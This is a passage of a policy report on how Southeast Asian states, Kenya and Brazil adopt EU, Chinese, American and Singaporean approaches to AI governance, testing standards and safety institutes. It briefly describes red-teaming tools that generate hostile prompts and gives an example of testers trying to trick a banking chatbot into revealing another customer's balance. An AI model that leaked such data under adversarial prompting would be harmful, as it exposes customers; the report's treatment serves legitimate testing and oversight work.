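ASEAN's member states wrote the supplement jointly and consulted Accenture, a consulting firm. One of its four case studies covers Accenture's internal AI programme, and its estimate that generative AI could be worth nearly S$6 trillion to the Asia-Pacific region by 2038 comes from an Accenture report. Accenture sells advice on responsible AI, so it stands to gain from guidance of this kind. The member states could have consulted an expert with less of a stake in the result.

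### Singapore's testing tools

Singapore's government set up the AI Verify Foundation in June 2023 to bring companies into its work on testing. The foundation has more than 150 member organizations. A year later, IMDA and its partners released Moonshot, the free program the allied network used for its multilingual prompts.

Besides running benchmarks, Moonshot helps with red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Its "attack modules" generate and vary hostile prompts automatically. It also produces a report with scores for managers with no technical training. Some of the benchmarks come from MLCommons, a US-based industry consortium, and others from the Beijing Academy of AI. A ministry in Laos or the Philippines that uses Moonshot may therefore be running Chinese, American and Singaporean tests together.

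IMDA also offers a starter kit for testing applications built on language models, and a sandbox in which companies try out testing methods on real products. Singapore's AI safety institute led or co-led several of the allied network's joint tests. Outside that network, Singapore organized a red-teaming challenge to see how advanced models handle the region's languages and values. Participants included experts from Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam as well as China, India, Japan and South Korea, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an essay by IMDA officials. Few other governments in the allied network have brought Chinese experts into their testing work.

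### A testing standard at ISO and the IEC

Enterprise Singapore and IMDA's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a press release of 20 April, announced that Singapore had proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard for testing generative AI. Other countries had already voted on the proposal in 2025.

The proposal covers systems that take text and return text, such as chatbots, summarizers and code generators. According to *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8 Artificial intelligence*, a page where the British standards body BSI invited comments, the document would set requirements and give guidance for assessing quality, including safety. It would cover what a test has to include, how to analyse and document the results, and when to use benchmarking or red teaming. For instance, a regulator comparing three banking chatbots would want a benchmark that asks them all the same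 questions. It would want red teamers, who can change tactics after each reply, to find out whether a customer could trick one of the chatbots into revealing another customer's balance.

Red teaming here means attacks through prompts. It does not cover images, sound, poisoning the training data, or reconstructing that data from the model.

The proposal deliberately omits numerical requirements, such as a minimum number of prompts. Two laboratories could therefore both follow the standard while one asks a chatbot 100 questions and the other asks 10,000. Their results wouldn't be very comparable, although comparability is one of Singapore's stated aims. But a fixed number would suit some systems badly and soon become outdated. TC260's chatbot standard sets such numbers, but they are unlikely to enter an ISO standard through this document as long as its scope excludes them.

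The proposal passes through these stages:

1. **Proposal.** A national standards body suggests a project. Members of the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, called SC 42, vote on it and offer experts. According to ISS's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, from the Serbian standards institute, voting on this proposal closed on 10 June 2025.
2. **Drafting.** A working group writes the text. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body, gives 12 September 2025 as the start of the project. In 2026 ISO listed it as an approved work item for which a working group had prepared a draft.
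3. **Committee.** The national bodies in SC 42 comment on the draft, and the experts revise it until there is broad agreement.
4. **Approval and publication.** ISO/IEC 42119-8 is planned as a technical specification, which needs the support of two thirds of the voting members. A full international standard has to get through a further, wider ballot. ISO normally reviews a specification after three years and can then upgrade or withdraw it.

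China and the United States both take part in SC 42, where each can ask for changes but cannot dictate the text. More than 35 national bodies were due at the subcommittee's April meeting in Singapore, ten months after the vote. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said at the meeting that standard-setting "cannot afford to move at a glacial pace", according to *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework* (Galvez, 2026). One general part of the same series, an overview of AI testing, came out in November 2025, according to ISO's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

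The standard would remain voluntary after publication. Choy Sauw Kook of Enterprise Singapore, the national standards body, told the meeting that adoption depends on credible testing, certification and accreditation. Singapore has a head start because Enterprise Singapore already runs a programme to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 and accredit certifiers. A country without accredited laboratories could cite the new standard in a regulation but have no domestic body qualified to test against it.

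In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called at the UN for common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026).

### American and Chinese work with ASEAN

In the week before the April meeting, officials from ASEAN countries could attend a three-day course in Singapore on how to take part in writing AI standards. Enterprise Singapore and IMDA presented the course as part of their own capacity building, in partnership with the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). The agenda, ANSI's *Broad-Based Foundational Training Workshop on International AI Standardization* (2026), shows a larger American role than that description suggests. The deputy head of the US embassy opened the event, and a State Department official gave the welcome remarks. Choy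 gave the keynote speech.

Kimberly Lucy of Microsoft and Lenora Schweitzer of Google taught six sessions on subjects such as where countries make international standards and how to join SC 42. An Amazon Web Services policy manager spoke on the last day. Representatives of Singapore and Japan described their own countries' experience. Participants then had 75 minutes to draft an action plan for their country and presented the results in the afternoon.

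The US government funds the programme behind the course (ANSI, 2025). The programme's aims include helping countries adopt international standards and increasing the number of countries "aligned with the vision of the United States" (ANSI, *About GICS*). The course could still be useful to a country that doesn't share that vision, because an official who knows how SC 42 works can also vote against an American proposal there. None of the session titles mentions testing a model, so a regulator who took the course would be better prepared to negotiate a testing standard than to apply one.

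On 12 June 2026 ANSI and Enterprise Singapore also signed a memorandum on standards for AI and other new technologies. According to ANSI (2026), they will exchange experts and training materials and, where possible, work towards "mutually supportive positions" in international bodies. This cooperation may be more useful to Washington than the course, since Singapore is influential in ASEAN.

| Date | American activity | Chinese activity | Output |
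|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | ANSI course in Singapore | Science Ministry course in Shanghai, with participants from Brunei and Indonesia | Draft country action plans from the ANSI course |
| June 2026 | Memorandum between ANSI and Enterprise Singapore | | Agreement to cooperate on standards |
| July 2026 | | WAICO's founding agreement; Xi Jinping's promise of a cooperation centre with ASEAN | Signatures from seven of ASEAN's eleven members |
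| November 2026 | Advanced ANSI course scheduled in Tokyo | | Revised action plans, if participants finish them |

China has gained more signatures, while the United States has concentrated on the committees that write standards. ASEAN's guides already refer readers to ISO and NIST, so the American course fits their recommendations more closely than China's courses, which have mostly covered industrial uses of AI. Standards Australia also works in the region, and in May and June 2025 it scheduled workshops on responsible AI in eight Southeast Asian capitals, from Manila to Bangkok.

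### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

At their summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, ASEAN's leaders agreed in a declaration to set up their own AI safety network (ASEAN, 2025). The network's tasks are to share knowledge, coordinate research and support national and regional safeguards, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. The leaders left their digital ministers to decide how the network would operate and who would pay for it.

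Malaysia proposed the ASEAN AI Safety Network and will host it. Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026) reported on 17 January that the digital ministers had endorsed the declaration. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected Launch 2026* describes a plan to open the secretariat early in 2026 under a council of senior ASEAN officials. The January endorsement appears to be the network's latest public milestone.

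If the network gets money and staff, it could do for ASEAN what the allied network does for its members, in languages such as Khmer and Lao that commercial developers have little reason to test. It may also become another place for outside powers to compete, because the plan provides for cooperation with industry and with ASEAN's "dialogue partners", which include China and the United States. A partner that paid for the first joint test would probably have considerable influence over the method. Contributions from members would reduce that risk, but the poorer members may not be able to afford much.

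### Malaysia between suppliers

In July 2026, Malaysia was one of the first 29 countries to sign WAICO's agreement. Its large data-centre industry depends heavily on American-designed chips. When its ties with China and the United States came into conflict in 2025, Malaysia put the United States first, at least in public.

In May of that year Teo Nie Ching, the deputy communications minister, announced that Malaysia would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips by 2026. Days earlier, the US Commerce Department had warned that using those chips could break American export rules. Teo's office withdrew the remarks on Huawei a day later, and the trade ministry described the project as a private one. In July the ministry began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips, which Washington feared were reaching China through Malaysia. That rule is binding and serves American policy, but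 it controls where chips go and does not address the safety of AI systems.

Malaysia has so far relied on voluntary guidance for AI safety, including national guidelines that its science ministry published in 2024. It also plans an AI law, and in late 2025 the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, was aiming to have a bill ready by about June 2026. This timetable doesn't show whose approach the bill will follow. Even a draft may not be a reliable guide to the final law, since Vietnam's lawmakers dropped EU-style duties for general-purpose models from their draft within two months.

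There are reasons to expect Malaysia's AI law to fall between Singapore's approach and Europe's. Malaysia has backed light-touch guidance in ASEAN for years, and its officials know that guidance well. But a law needs duties and penalties, which the ASEAN guides don't contain, and the EU AI Act is the obvious place to find them. The drafters can also expect more resistance than a voluntary guide would meet. An association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google asked Hanoi for an 18-month moratorium two days before Vietnam's law took effect (Kashyap, 2026, *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*).

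### Levels of adoption

| Foreign source | ASEAN | Singapore | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's frameworks | Cite: both guides follow them closely | Its own | Endorse: through the 2024 ASEAN guide |
| EU rules | Cite: ethics guidelines in 2024, AI Act in 2025 | No clear adoption | No clear adoption |
| TC260 standards | Cite: Framework 1.0, in an appendix | No clear adoption | No clear adoption |
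| Chinese institutions | No clear adoption; China has promised a centre | Has not signed the WAICO agreement | Take part: signed the WAICO agreement |
| American standards and training | Cite: several NIST documents | Take part: course and memorandum with ANSI | No clear adoption of safety rules |
| Allied network | Not a member | Take part: founding member | Not a member |

Nothing in the table is binding. ASEAN has no regulator of its own, and in 2024 it only encouraged government authorities to refer to its guide when making policy.

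Singapore could go further when it chairs ASEAN in 2027. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, has announced plans for shared AI tools and easier cross-border data flows (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). The list of preferred testing tools that ASEAN suggested in 2025 would fit well with those plans, and Moonshot would be an obvious first entry. If bank regulators or health ministries then asked suppliers for results from the listed tools, Singapore's tests would become compulsory in practice, even without a binding ASEAN rule.

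## Kenya: a member of both the Chinese-led and the allied body

Kenya was the only African country at the allied network's launch in San Francisco in November 2024. Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* reports that Philip Thigo, the special envoy on technology, represented it there. Thigo works in the president's office, according to WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. Kenya joined the network of technical bodies through its diplomats because it had no testing institute.

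The Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy (the ICT ministry) probably handled WAICO. It leads Kenya's work on AI policy, and its minister, William Kabogo, deals with China on digital projects. The evidence is indirect because SESEC's list of signatories names only countries.

Kenyan officials seem to have wanted different things from the two sides. A month before the signing, Kabogo met the Chinese ambassador to discuss connectivity, digital inclusion and the Digital Superhighway, Kenya's national broadband programme (Telecompaper, *Kenya and China seek deeper ties to drive digital transformation*). AI safety was not among the main topics. Kenya's work with the UN and the allied network has been more about influence. *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules* (Orwongo, 2026) describes Kenya as trying to shape the institutions that will govern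 AI, and credits it with helping to establish the UN's scientific panel on AI and the UN's Global Dialogue.

### What Kenya has written down

Kenya launched its National AI Strategy for 2025–2030 on 27 March 2025. Bizcommunity's *Kenya launches national strategy for responsible AI development* reports that the working group behind it included government agencies, companies, academics and "development partners" (foreign donors and aid agencies). *Shaping the national discourse on artificial intelligence* (Thiga, 2026) describes the strategy's goal as turning Kenya from a consumer of AI into a net exporter. The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* gives a figure of about $1.2 billion for the plan, but a strategy doesn't itself release any money.

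The clearest foreign model for Kenya's strategy is the African Union's Continental AI Strategy. Villpress, a technology news site, describes Kenya's strategy as aligned with the African Union's and as taking a "soft" approach that relies on existing data protection law for now. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) explains that the African Union's text groups risks into environmental, system-level and structural ones, plus risks to African values. The text does not follow the EU's four risk classes.

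According to EY (2025), the Kenyan strategy also refers to two older proposals, the Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill of 2023 and a voluntary code of practice for AI that the Kenya Bureau of Standards drafted in 2024. The bill would have set up a professional society and required licences, but critics cited by Okolo and Raji found it narrow and hard to enforce.

Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill, published on 19 February 2026, was much more ambitious. The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026) describes an independent AI Commissioner who would sort systems into four risk classes, inspect premises, keep a public register of high-risk systems and impose fines. Anyone who used a high-risk system without first assessing its risks could face a fine of up to 5 million shillings (just under $40,000), two years in prison, or both. The commissioner's office could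 accept grants and donations as well as public money, so a foreign donor could presumably have helped fund it.

The bill borrowed heavily from the EU AI Act, according to TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026). This may have hurt its chances. Vellum's *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges* reports that some people in Kenyan technology policy thought the bill premature and too influenced by foreign models, particularly the EU's.

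In October the Senate's ICT committee rejected the bill. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* that the committee considered the penalties too harsh and the duties too heavy for a young industry. Many Kenyan AI companies are small and adapt open-source tools for farming, health care or lending, so the worry was reasonable. On 4 December, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* that a Senate committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill.

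Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy began drafting a national policy on AI and emerging technologies in November 2025 with KICTANet, a Kenyan technology policy network, and UK International Development (TechAfrica News, 2025). Britain paid for the process and offered expertise. The ministry planned to finish by June 2026, according to *Kenya Begins Drafting National AI and Emerging Technologies Policy* (Chepkorir, 2026), but its *Call for Comments* (2026) set a deadline of 4 August for comments on a draft.

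The draft proposes risk tiers, with impact assessments and independent audits for high-risk systems, according to Techpoint Africa's *Kenya’s draft AI policy is open for public feedback*. The draft cites large investments by the United States, the EU, Britain, China, India and Brazil as evidence that infrastructure matters, not as models for regulation. British funding doesn't seem to have made the draft especially friendly to Western suppliers. Issaias and Khaoma, lawyers at Bowmans, write that critical systems would have to run on servers in Kenya, a rule that American and Chinese cloud companies would dislike equally.

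Issaias and Khaoma also note that the policy would create no binding duties by itself. But one of its proposals, which would let the minister recognize compliance with a "substantially equivalent" foreign regime, could strongly affect whose rules count in Kenya. Suppose a hospital wants to buy software for sorting emergency patients, and one supplier has a European conformity assessment while another has a Chinese test report. The minister would have to decide whether either regime is as strict as Kenya's, using criteria that nobody has written yet.

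The data protection commissioner's office also has a draft guidance note on AI, which cites only national laws, according to CIPESA, a Uganda-based organization that works on technology policy in Africa. CIPESA also wants Kenya's draft AI policy to follow regional and international frameworks more closely (Kambua, 2026, *CIPESA Urges Kenya to Align and Strengthen Its Draft AI Policy*).

### What Kenya has received

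The allied network has given Kenya practice in testing models in Kiswahili, which it could hardly have got elsewhere. Kenyans wrote some of the tasks for the July 2025 agent test and judged the Kiswahili answers, and what they learned is useful for testing imported chatbots. But probably few people were involved, and Kenya has no institute to keep them together.

Britain's help with the draft policy is also capacity building, although it paid for drafting rather than testing. Kenya's other Western partners are mostly private. In September 2026 Kenya signed a joint declaration with Anthropic on responsible AI, research and applications (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*). A declaration is still a long way from early access to models, which even Britain can't take for granted.

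In the same month, Kenya agreed to a five-year programme with Stanford University's Hoover Institution on using data and AI in policy, beginning with El Niño monitoring, according to Whitehead (2026) in *Kenya Signs Five-Year AI and Data Pact With Stanford's Hoover Institution*. A partnership with India and Italy aims for 15 pilot applications by 2026 and 100 projects later (*Italy-India-Kenya AI Pact to Drive Inclusive Innovation Across Africa*, 2026). Both agreements are about using AI, and neither came through the allied network.

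China's contribution is mostly infrastructure and training. During President William Ruto's state visit in 2025, Kenya and China signed 20 memoranda and other frameworks covering many sectors, including the digital economy, according to *Kenya Secures Major Deals*, from the Office of the President of Kenya. Kenya's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) expected the agreements to support the rollout of the Digital Superhighway. The agreements don't show how much cable has been laid.

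Kenya also took part in the Chinese Science Ministry's course in April 2026. The course had 21 participants from 12 countries, so Kenya had at most ten places and probably one or two. In November a Chinese team taught a two-day course in Nairobi on AI in the media (Global Times, *China launches AI media training in Kenya to boost digital cooperation*, 2026). It was for production, creative, digital and technical staff, not regulators.

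None of this came from WAICO, which had barely begun to exist. After China ratified the agreement in November, its foreign ministry promised to focus on practical cooperation and capacity building in the Global South, according to Mchunu. For Kenya, that could mean more course places, or perhaps the computing power that the allied network doesn't supply. Techpoint Africa reports that Kenya's ICT ministry wants to address the shortage of computing power through a national programme to share it with researchers and start-ups, along with regional tax relief on AI chips, but both are still proposals.

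### Who could test a model

The draft policy proposes a Kenya AI Safety Institute, which would test models, try to make them misbehave, run benchmarks and track incidents. The Nairobi newspaper The Star (2026) reports that it would assess high-risk systems before they go into wide use. As proposed, the institute would give Kenya what a member of the allied network needs, but in December 2026 the policy was still unfinished and the institute had no staff or budget of its own.

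Kenya has moved faster on coordination. On 30 June 2026 the cabinet set up a standing committee on AI to steer the strategy and coordinate policy, according to *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. The draft policy would add a national council. Neither the ministers nor the council would be able to tell whether a chatbot gives dangerous answers in Kiswahili. The institute's remit might also become too wide because, as the Kenyan business site Khusoko notes, the policy covers blockchain, robotics and quantum computing as well as AI.

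A university could fill the gap sooner. The AI capacity-building centre at Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology became a founding member of a UN-supported training network in July 2026, according to the university. If Kenya's central bank wanted to check a lender's Kiswahili chatbot, it could hire two of the university's researchers, have them download the allied network's prompts, and ask the people who judged answers in the earlier tests to help. A first test would take a few weeks, and the bank could make passing it a condition of the lender's licence without waiting for an AI law. The work would also give the proposed institute some experienced recruits.

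### Levels of adoption

| Foreign model | Kenya's level | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Allied network's testing methods | Take part | Work on the joint tests; no Kenyan rule requires the methods |
| EU AI Act | Cite, but only in a bill | A Senate committee rejected the bill |
| African Union strategy | Endorse | The 2025 strategy is aligned with it |
| WAICO and Chinese training | Take part | Signed the agreement, had not ratified it by 10 November; sent people to courses |
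| TC260 standards | No clear adoption | |
| American rules and standards | No clear adoption | The declaration with Anthropic is an agreement with a company |

The Data Protection Act of 2019, a binding law that isn't about AI, gives people some protection against automated decisions. It resembles the EU's data protection regulation in many respects, so European rules already affect AI in Kenya a little.

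### Whether it pays to belong to both

The case for joining both bodies is that they offer different things and neither requires exclusive membership. The allied network teaches testing but doesn't build broadband, while China's courses have mostly covered uses of AI. A country that both sides want as a member may also get better offers from each. Kenya has made a similar choice before. In 2024 it became a full member of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a Beijing-based rival to the World Bank, without having to leave the World Bank (Kibii, 2024, *Kenya joins Asian bank rivaling IMF, World Bank*). In an opinion piece republished by allAfrica as *Kenya* (2026), Elijah Mwangi argues for treating AI as a field for cooperation instead of "another arena for strategic containment".

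But every organization brings meetings, drafts and questionnaires, and Kenya keeps joining more of them. In August 2026 it won approval to join the Digital Cooperation Organization (Ngugi 2026, *Kenya Set to Join 24-Country Digital Cooperation Organization*). It will also host an international summit on military AI (Nyambura, *Kenya to host global military AI Summit, a first for Africa*). CIPESA complains that Kenya is working on a strategy, a bill and a policy at home at the same time (CADE, *CIPESA calls for stronger safeguards in Kenya’s draft AI policy*). A government committee has also proposed a separate framework on AI-enabled cyber threats, Whitehead reported in December (2026, *Kenya Committee Proposes National Framework to Counter AI-Enabled Cyber Threats and Deepfakes*).

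The critics are right that two years in the allied network have not led to an enforceable AI rule, but their explanation is less convincing. The Senate committee objected to the bill's penalties and compliance costs, and more officials or fewer meetings would not have changed either. Different people also did the work, with a senator sponsoring the bill, the president's envoy representing Kenya at the network's launch, and the ICT ministry writing the policy. WAICO can hardly have distracted any of them, because it had not started operating when the committee rejected the bill.

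The case for joining both bodies is also only partly proven, because the network's benefits have been small and WAICO has so far only promised benefits. The planned institute may be the network's biggest effect on Kenya, since its name and functions closely match those of the network's founding institutes in 2024. That influence is plausible, but the draft's history does not establish it.

Double membership therefore looks worth keeping, mainly because it has had few drawbacks for Kenya so far. If the ICT ministry has only a few people to send, it should send those who will test models to the network's exercises and those who plan broadband or digital services to the Chinese courses. The network has named only open-weight models in its joint tests, and Kenya's links with China don't affect who can see those. But if members began sharing the weaknesses of unreleased American models, the US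 government might not want a WAICO member to take part.

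## Whose model the adopted rules resemble

The table compares the adopting cases as they stood in early December 2026 and adds Brazil. None of the countries marked "signed" for WAICO had ratified the agreement by 10 November. The level of adoption refers to the closest foreign model in each case.

| Case | Bodies joined | Training or practice received | Form of AI rule | Closest foreign model | Level of adoption | Duty on frontier risks |
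|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | WAICO (signed) | Red-teaming exercise run by Singapore | Binding law since March 2026 | EU | Make binding | None; in the drafts but not the law |
| Kazakhstan | WAICO (signed) | Chinese workshop, October 2025 | Binding law since January 2026 | EU, in parts | Make binding | None |
| Singapore | Allied network | American standards course, as co-host | Voluntary frameworks and tests | Its own | Not applicable | None |
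| Malaysia | WAICO (signed) | Red-teaming exercise run by Singapore | Voluntary guidelines; law planned | Singapore, through ASEAN | Endorse | None |
| ASEAN | Neither | American standards course | Voluntary guides | Singapore | Cite | None; one page of discussion |
| Kenya | Allied network, WAICO (signed) | Joint tests, Chinese courses | Strategy and draft policy | African Union | Endorse | None; safety institute proposed |
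| Brazil | WAICO (signed) | Chinese workshop, October 2025 | Bill in Congress; some binding sector rules | EU | Cite, but only in a bill | None in force |

Five of the six countries have signed WAICO's agreement, but none of them has clearly adopted a Chinese safety rule. Kazakhstan and Brazil sent officials to the same workshop in Shanghai, but Kazakhstan's law and Brazil's bill both resemble European rules. The workshop came too late to have much effect on Kazakhstan's law, and Brazil's Senate had passed its bill ten months before it was held.

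The countries differ mainly in how far they have got with legislation. Vietnam and Kazakhstan have laws in force, Brazil's bill has passed one chamber, a Senate committee rejected Kenya's bill, and Singapore has chosen to rely on voluntary tests. Seven cases are too few to estimate percentages for importing countries in general, and four of the seven are in Southeast Asia, where Singapore has unusual influence.

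### Brazil's bill

Brazil had spent years on a risk-based AI bill before it signed WAICO's agreement. The law firm Covington's *Key Votes Expected on Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Legal Framework* (2024) describes the bill as modelled on the EU AI Act. According to Okolo and Raji, the bill has two main risk classes, excessive and high, and requires an assessment before a system reaches the market. Companies would have to test high-risk systems for safety, and public bodies would have to offer citizens an explanation and human review of decisions involving AI, according to GDA's *Brasil foca mais em risco imediato do que no 'existencial'*, an O Globo article.

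The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 10 December 2024, but it stalled in the Chamber of Deputies. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, agreed with the bill's rapporteur to hold a vote on 27 May 2026, but it never took place. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), also by a law firm, attributes the delay to political deadlock, disputed provisions and the election calendar. In July Congress postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reports that 37 other proposals had been attached to the bill by 1 October. The bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November, according to Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026).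 Even a quick vote might not settle the matter, because significant changes would send the bill back to the Senate, as Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act* explains.

In December 2025 the government also sent the Chamber a companion bill to create a national AI governance system, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance*. A rival bill cleared its first committee in August 2026 and still has to go through three more, GDA reports. It would require regular audits of high-risk systems, by independent bodies or specialised in-house teams, and would punish some uses of unlabelled AI content, such as fraud, with up to eight years in prison.

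The most disputed part of Brazil's bill is a copyright rule that it did not take from Europe. The Senate's text would require companies to pay rights holders for copyrighted work used to train commercial AI, which The Rio Times calls stricter than the rules in the EU, Japan or the United States. Technology companies warn that developers would train their models elsewhere. Artists' groups reply that unless payment is enforceable, the companies will profit from their work without paying for it.

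Brazil also faces American pressure over technology regulation. *Brazil Shelves Big Tech Antitrust Bill Under US Pressure* (Silva, 2026) reports that the government paused a separate competition bill on large technology companies after US tariff threats, opposition manoeuvres and industry lobbying. The lower house had still recorded no vote on that bill by 1 December, according to *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote* (Mann, 2026). Some of the same companies would have to follow the AI law, so its supporters can probably expect similar pressure.

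Brazilian regulators have written their own binding rules for AI in individual sectors. Since 26 August 2026, doctors have had to keep the final say over diagnoses, and no AI system may give a patient a diagnosis directly. Telecoms companies must follow eight principles when they use AI, including non-discrimination and explainability. TozziniFreire attributes the sector rules to the lack of a general AI law. They resemble the sector-by-sector regulation that the White House's Michael Kratsios recommended in New Delhi, but the telecoms rule dates from April 2025, ten months before his speech.

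### What surveys of AI laws can show

The broadest survey, by Okolo and Raji, covers strategies, laws and bills in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania as of July 2025. It compares the texts, region by region, with the EU AI Act and the OECD's AI principles. It doesn't score a defined sample of laws or use Chinese or Singaporean rules as benchmarks, so it is good for finding European influence but would miss most other kinds.

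European influence is easy to find in Latin America. Chile's bill sorts AI systems into unacceptable, high, limited and no risk, very close to the EU's four classes. Mexico's has three classes and would require official approval before anyone deployed a system. Argentina's is also risk-based. Nigeria's main bill, by contrast, provides for risk assessments but doesn't set up classes.

Regional bodies have moved further from the European text. The African Union's strategy shares some wording with the EU AI Act, but it has a separate category for environmental risks, such as electronic waste and data centres that threaten water supplies. Latin American governments based their 2023 Santiago Declaration on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the AI treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU,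 but none of the countries in the survey had signed it. Governments may be more willing to borrow European wording, which they can edit, than to sign a European treaty.

Trackers are less useful for judging influence. Faveri and colleagues point to a dataset of more than 200 American laws and regulations on AI and another of more than 1,400 standards, but a count of documents can't be used to tell who copied whom. The tracker that accompanies *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race* (Blablová, Němečková and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU's cooperation on AI with twelve partners, including Singapore and Malaysia. Neither country has clearly adopted a European AI rule, although Singapore also has a Digital Partnership with the EU. Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Brazil, which have borrowed much more, are not among the twelve.

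At least two of WAICO's 38 members, Vietnam and Kazakhstan, have a general AI law in force, and both laws are risk-based and largely European in form. China and Brazil have binding rules for particular kinds or uses of AI. Kenya and Malaysia have only non-binding AI policies. The other 32 members still need to be checked one by one.

Okolo and Raji list 13 African countries that had an AI strategy or draft policy by July 2025. Six of them (46%) signed WAICO's agreement a year later. They were Algeria, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Senegal and Zambia. Of the African Union's other 42 members, seven (17%) signed. The numbers are small, but they suggest that WAICO attracted governments that were already working on AI policy, so if its members go on to pass more AI laws than their neighbours, WAICO may not be the reason.

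### Why the laws look European

A ministry that wants a general AI law has few finished texts to work from. The EU AI Act is one, and it is available in all of the EU's official languages, including Portuguese. China regulates AI through narrower measures and standards, and the United States has no general federal AI law, so the EU's influence comes partly from the lack of a comparable Chinese or US law. That influence began before the Act was final, as Brazil's bill dates from 2023, when the EU was still negotiating the text.

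Having a template doesn't explain why a country decides to write a law. Singapore's officials know the EU AI Act well but chose voluntary testing. Rules with similar wording can also impose different duties. At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys said the company had tried to use AI to map different rules onto each other, according to a transcript of the UN's *Safe, secure and trustworthy AI* session. He said "transparency" in an ISO standard meant that a model had to be explainable, while in the EU AI Act it meant that a company had to provide evidence such as system logs.

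A country's technology suppliers do not appear to determine whose AI rules it adopts. Some laws resemble the EU's, although Blablová and colleagues describe the EU as weak in frontier models and dependent on American models, cloud services and hardware. Vietnam and Kazakhstan buy from both American and Chinese companies, but neither American nor Chinese rules are prominent in their laws. Suppliers may still influence what a law leaves out, since large American companies have lobbied in Southeast Asia, but the omissions could have other causes.

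A country's type of government is a poor guide to which foreign text it chooses. Drafters in both Vietnam, a one-party state, and Brazil, a democracy, started from European ideas. Politics does seem to affect how fast a bill moves. Vietnam went from its October drafts to a law in about two months, while Brazil's bill has spent two years in its second chamber. Vietnam's parliament rarely resists the government, whereas in Brazil parties, companies and rights holders can all hold up a bill. The type of government also influences particular clauses, such as Vietnam's ban on falsified content that could seriously harm public order. But Singapore, where one party has governed for decades, has no binding AI law, so a strong government doesn't necessarily pass one.

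Domestic pressures explain more of the changes between the template and the final text. At a Brazilian debate in August, experts and government representatives wanted the law to protect journalism and copyright without blocking innovation, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026). Mexico's bill would require developers to get rights holders' consent before training on their work. In Kenya, concern about costs for young companies helped defeat a European-style bill. Vietnam and Kazakhstan added rules that reflect their wish to depend less on foreign infrastructure.

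The cases suggest that the European template best explains the structure of general AI laws, and that domestic politics best explains whether they pass and how drafters change them. The supplier's technology explains the least so far. Only two general AI laws are in force among the cases, so another case like Vietnam or Singapore could change that judgement.

### The EU's own delays

The EU has postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk AI, the part of the law that other countries have copied most. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Opponents of similar laws in other countries can now point out that even the EU wasn't ready for these duties.

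So far, the delay seems to have changed little in the adopting countries. The European Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, two days after Kazakhstan's president signed his country's law. Vietnam passed its law three weeks after the proposal and kept its high-risk duties, but dropped the duties for general-purpose models, which the EU had already begun to apply. The reported reasons for the trouble in Brazil and Kenya are domestic. In November 2026, Blablová and colleagues still counted developing regulation among the EU's strengths, although they studied cooperation, not foreign legislation.

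The delay may matter more for enforcement. Vietnam's deadlines for systems already in use fall in March and September 2027, before the EU's duties for high-risk systems start in December. Vietnamese officials will have to decide what a good conformity assessment looks like without European decisions on high-risk systems to learn from. If they struggle, other governments may become warier of the EU model.

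### Norms that arrive with the product

Comparing legal texts would miss much of China's influence if norms spread mainly with models and infrastructure, as Veronika Blablová suggests in the CEIAS collection. Chinese open-weight models are cheap and permissively licensed. In the same collection, Alicia García Herrero notes that one of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3, approaches frontier quality at a fraction of Western list prices. A government that builds its services on such models might gradually accept Chinese ideas about safety.

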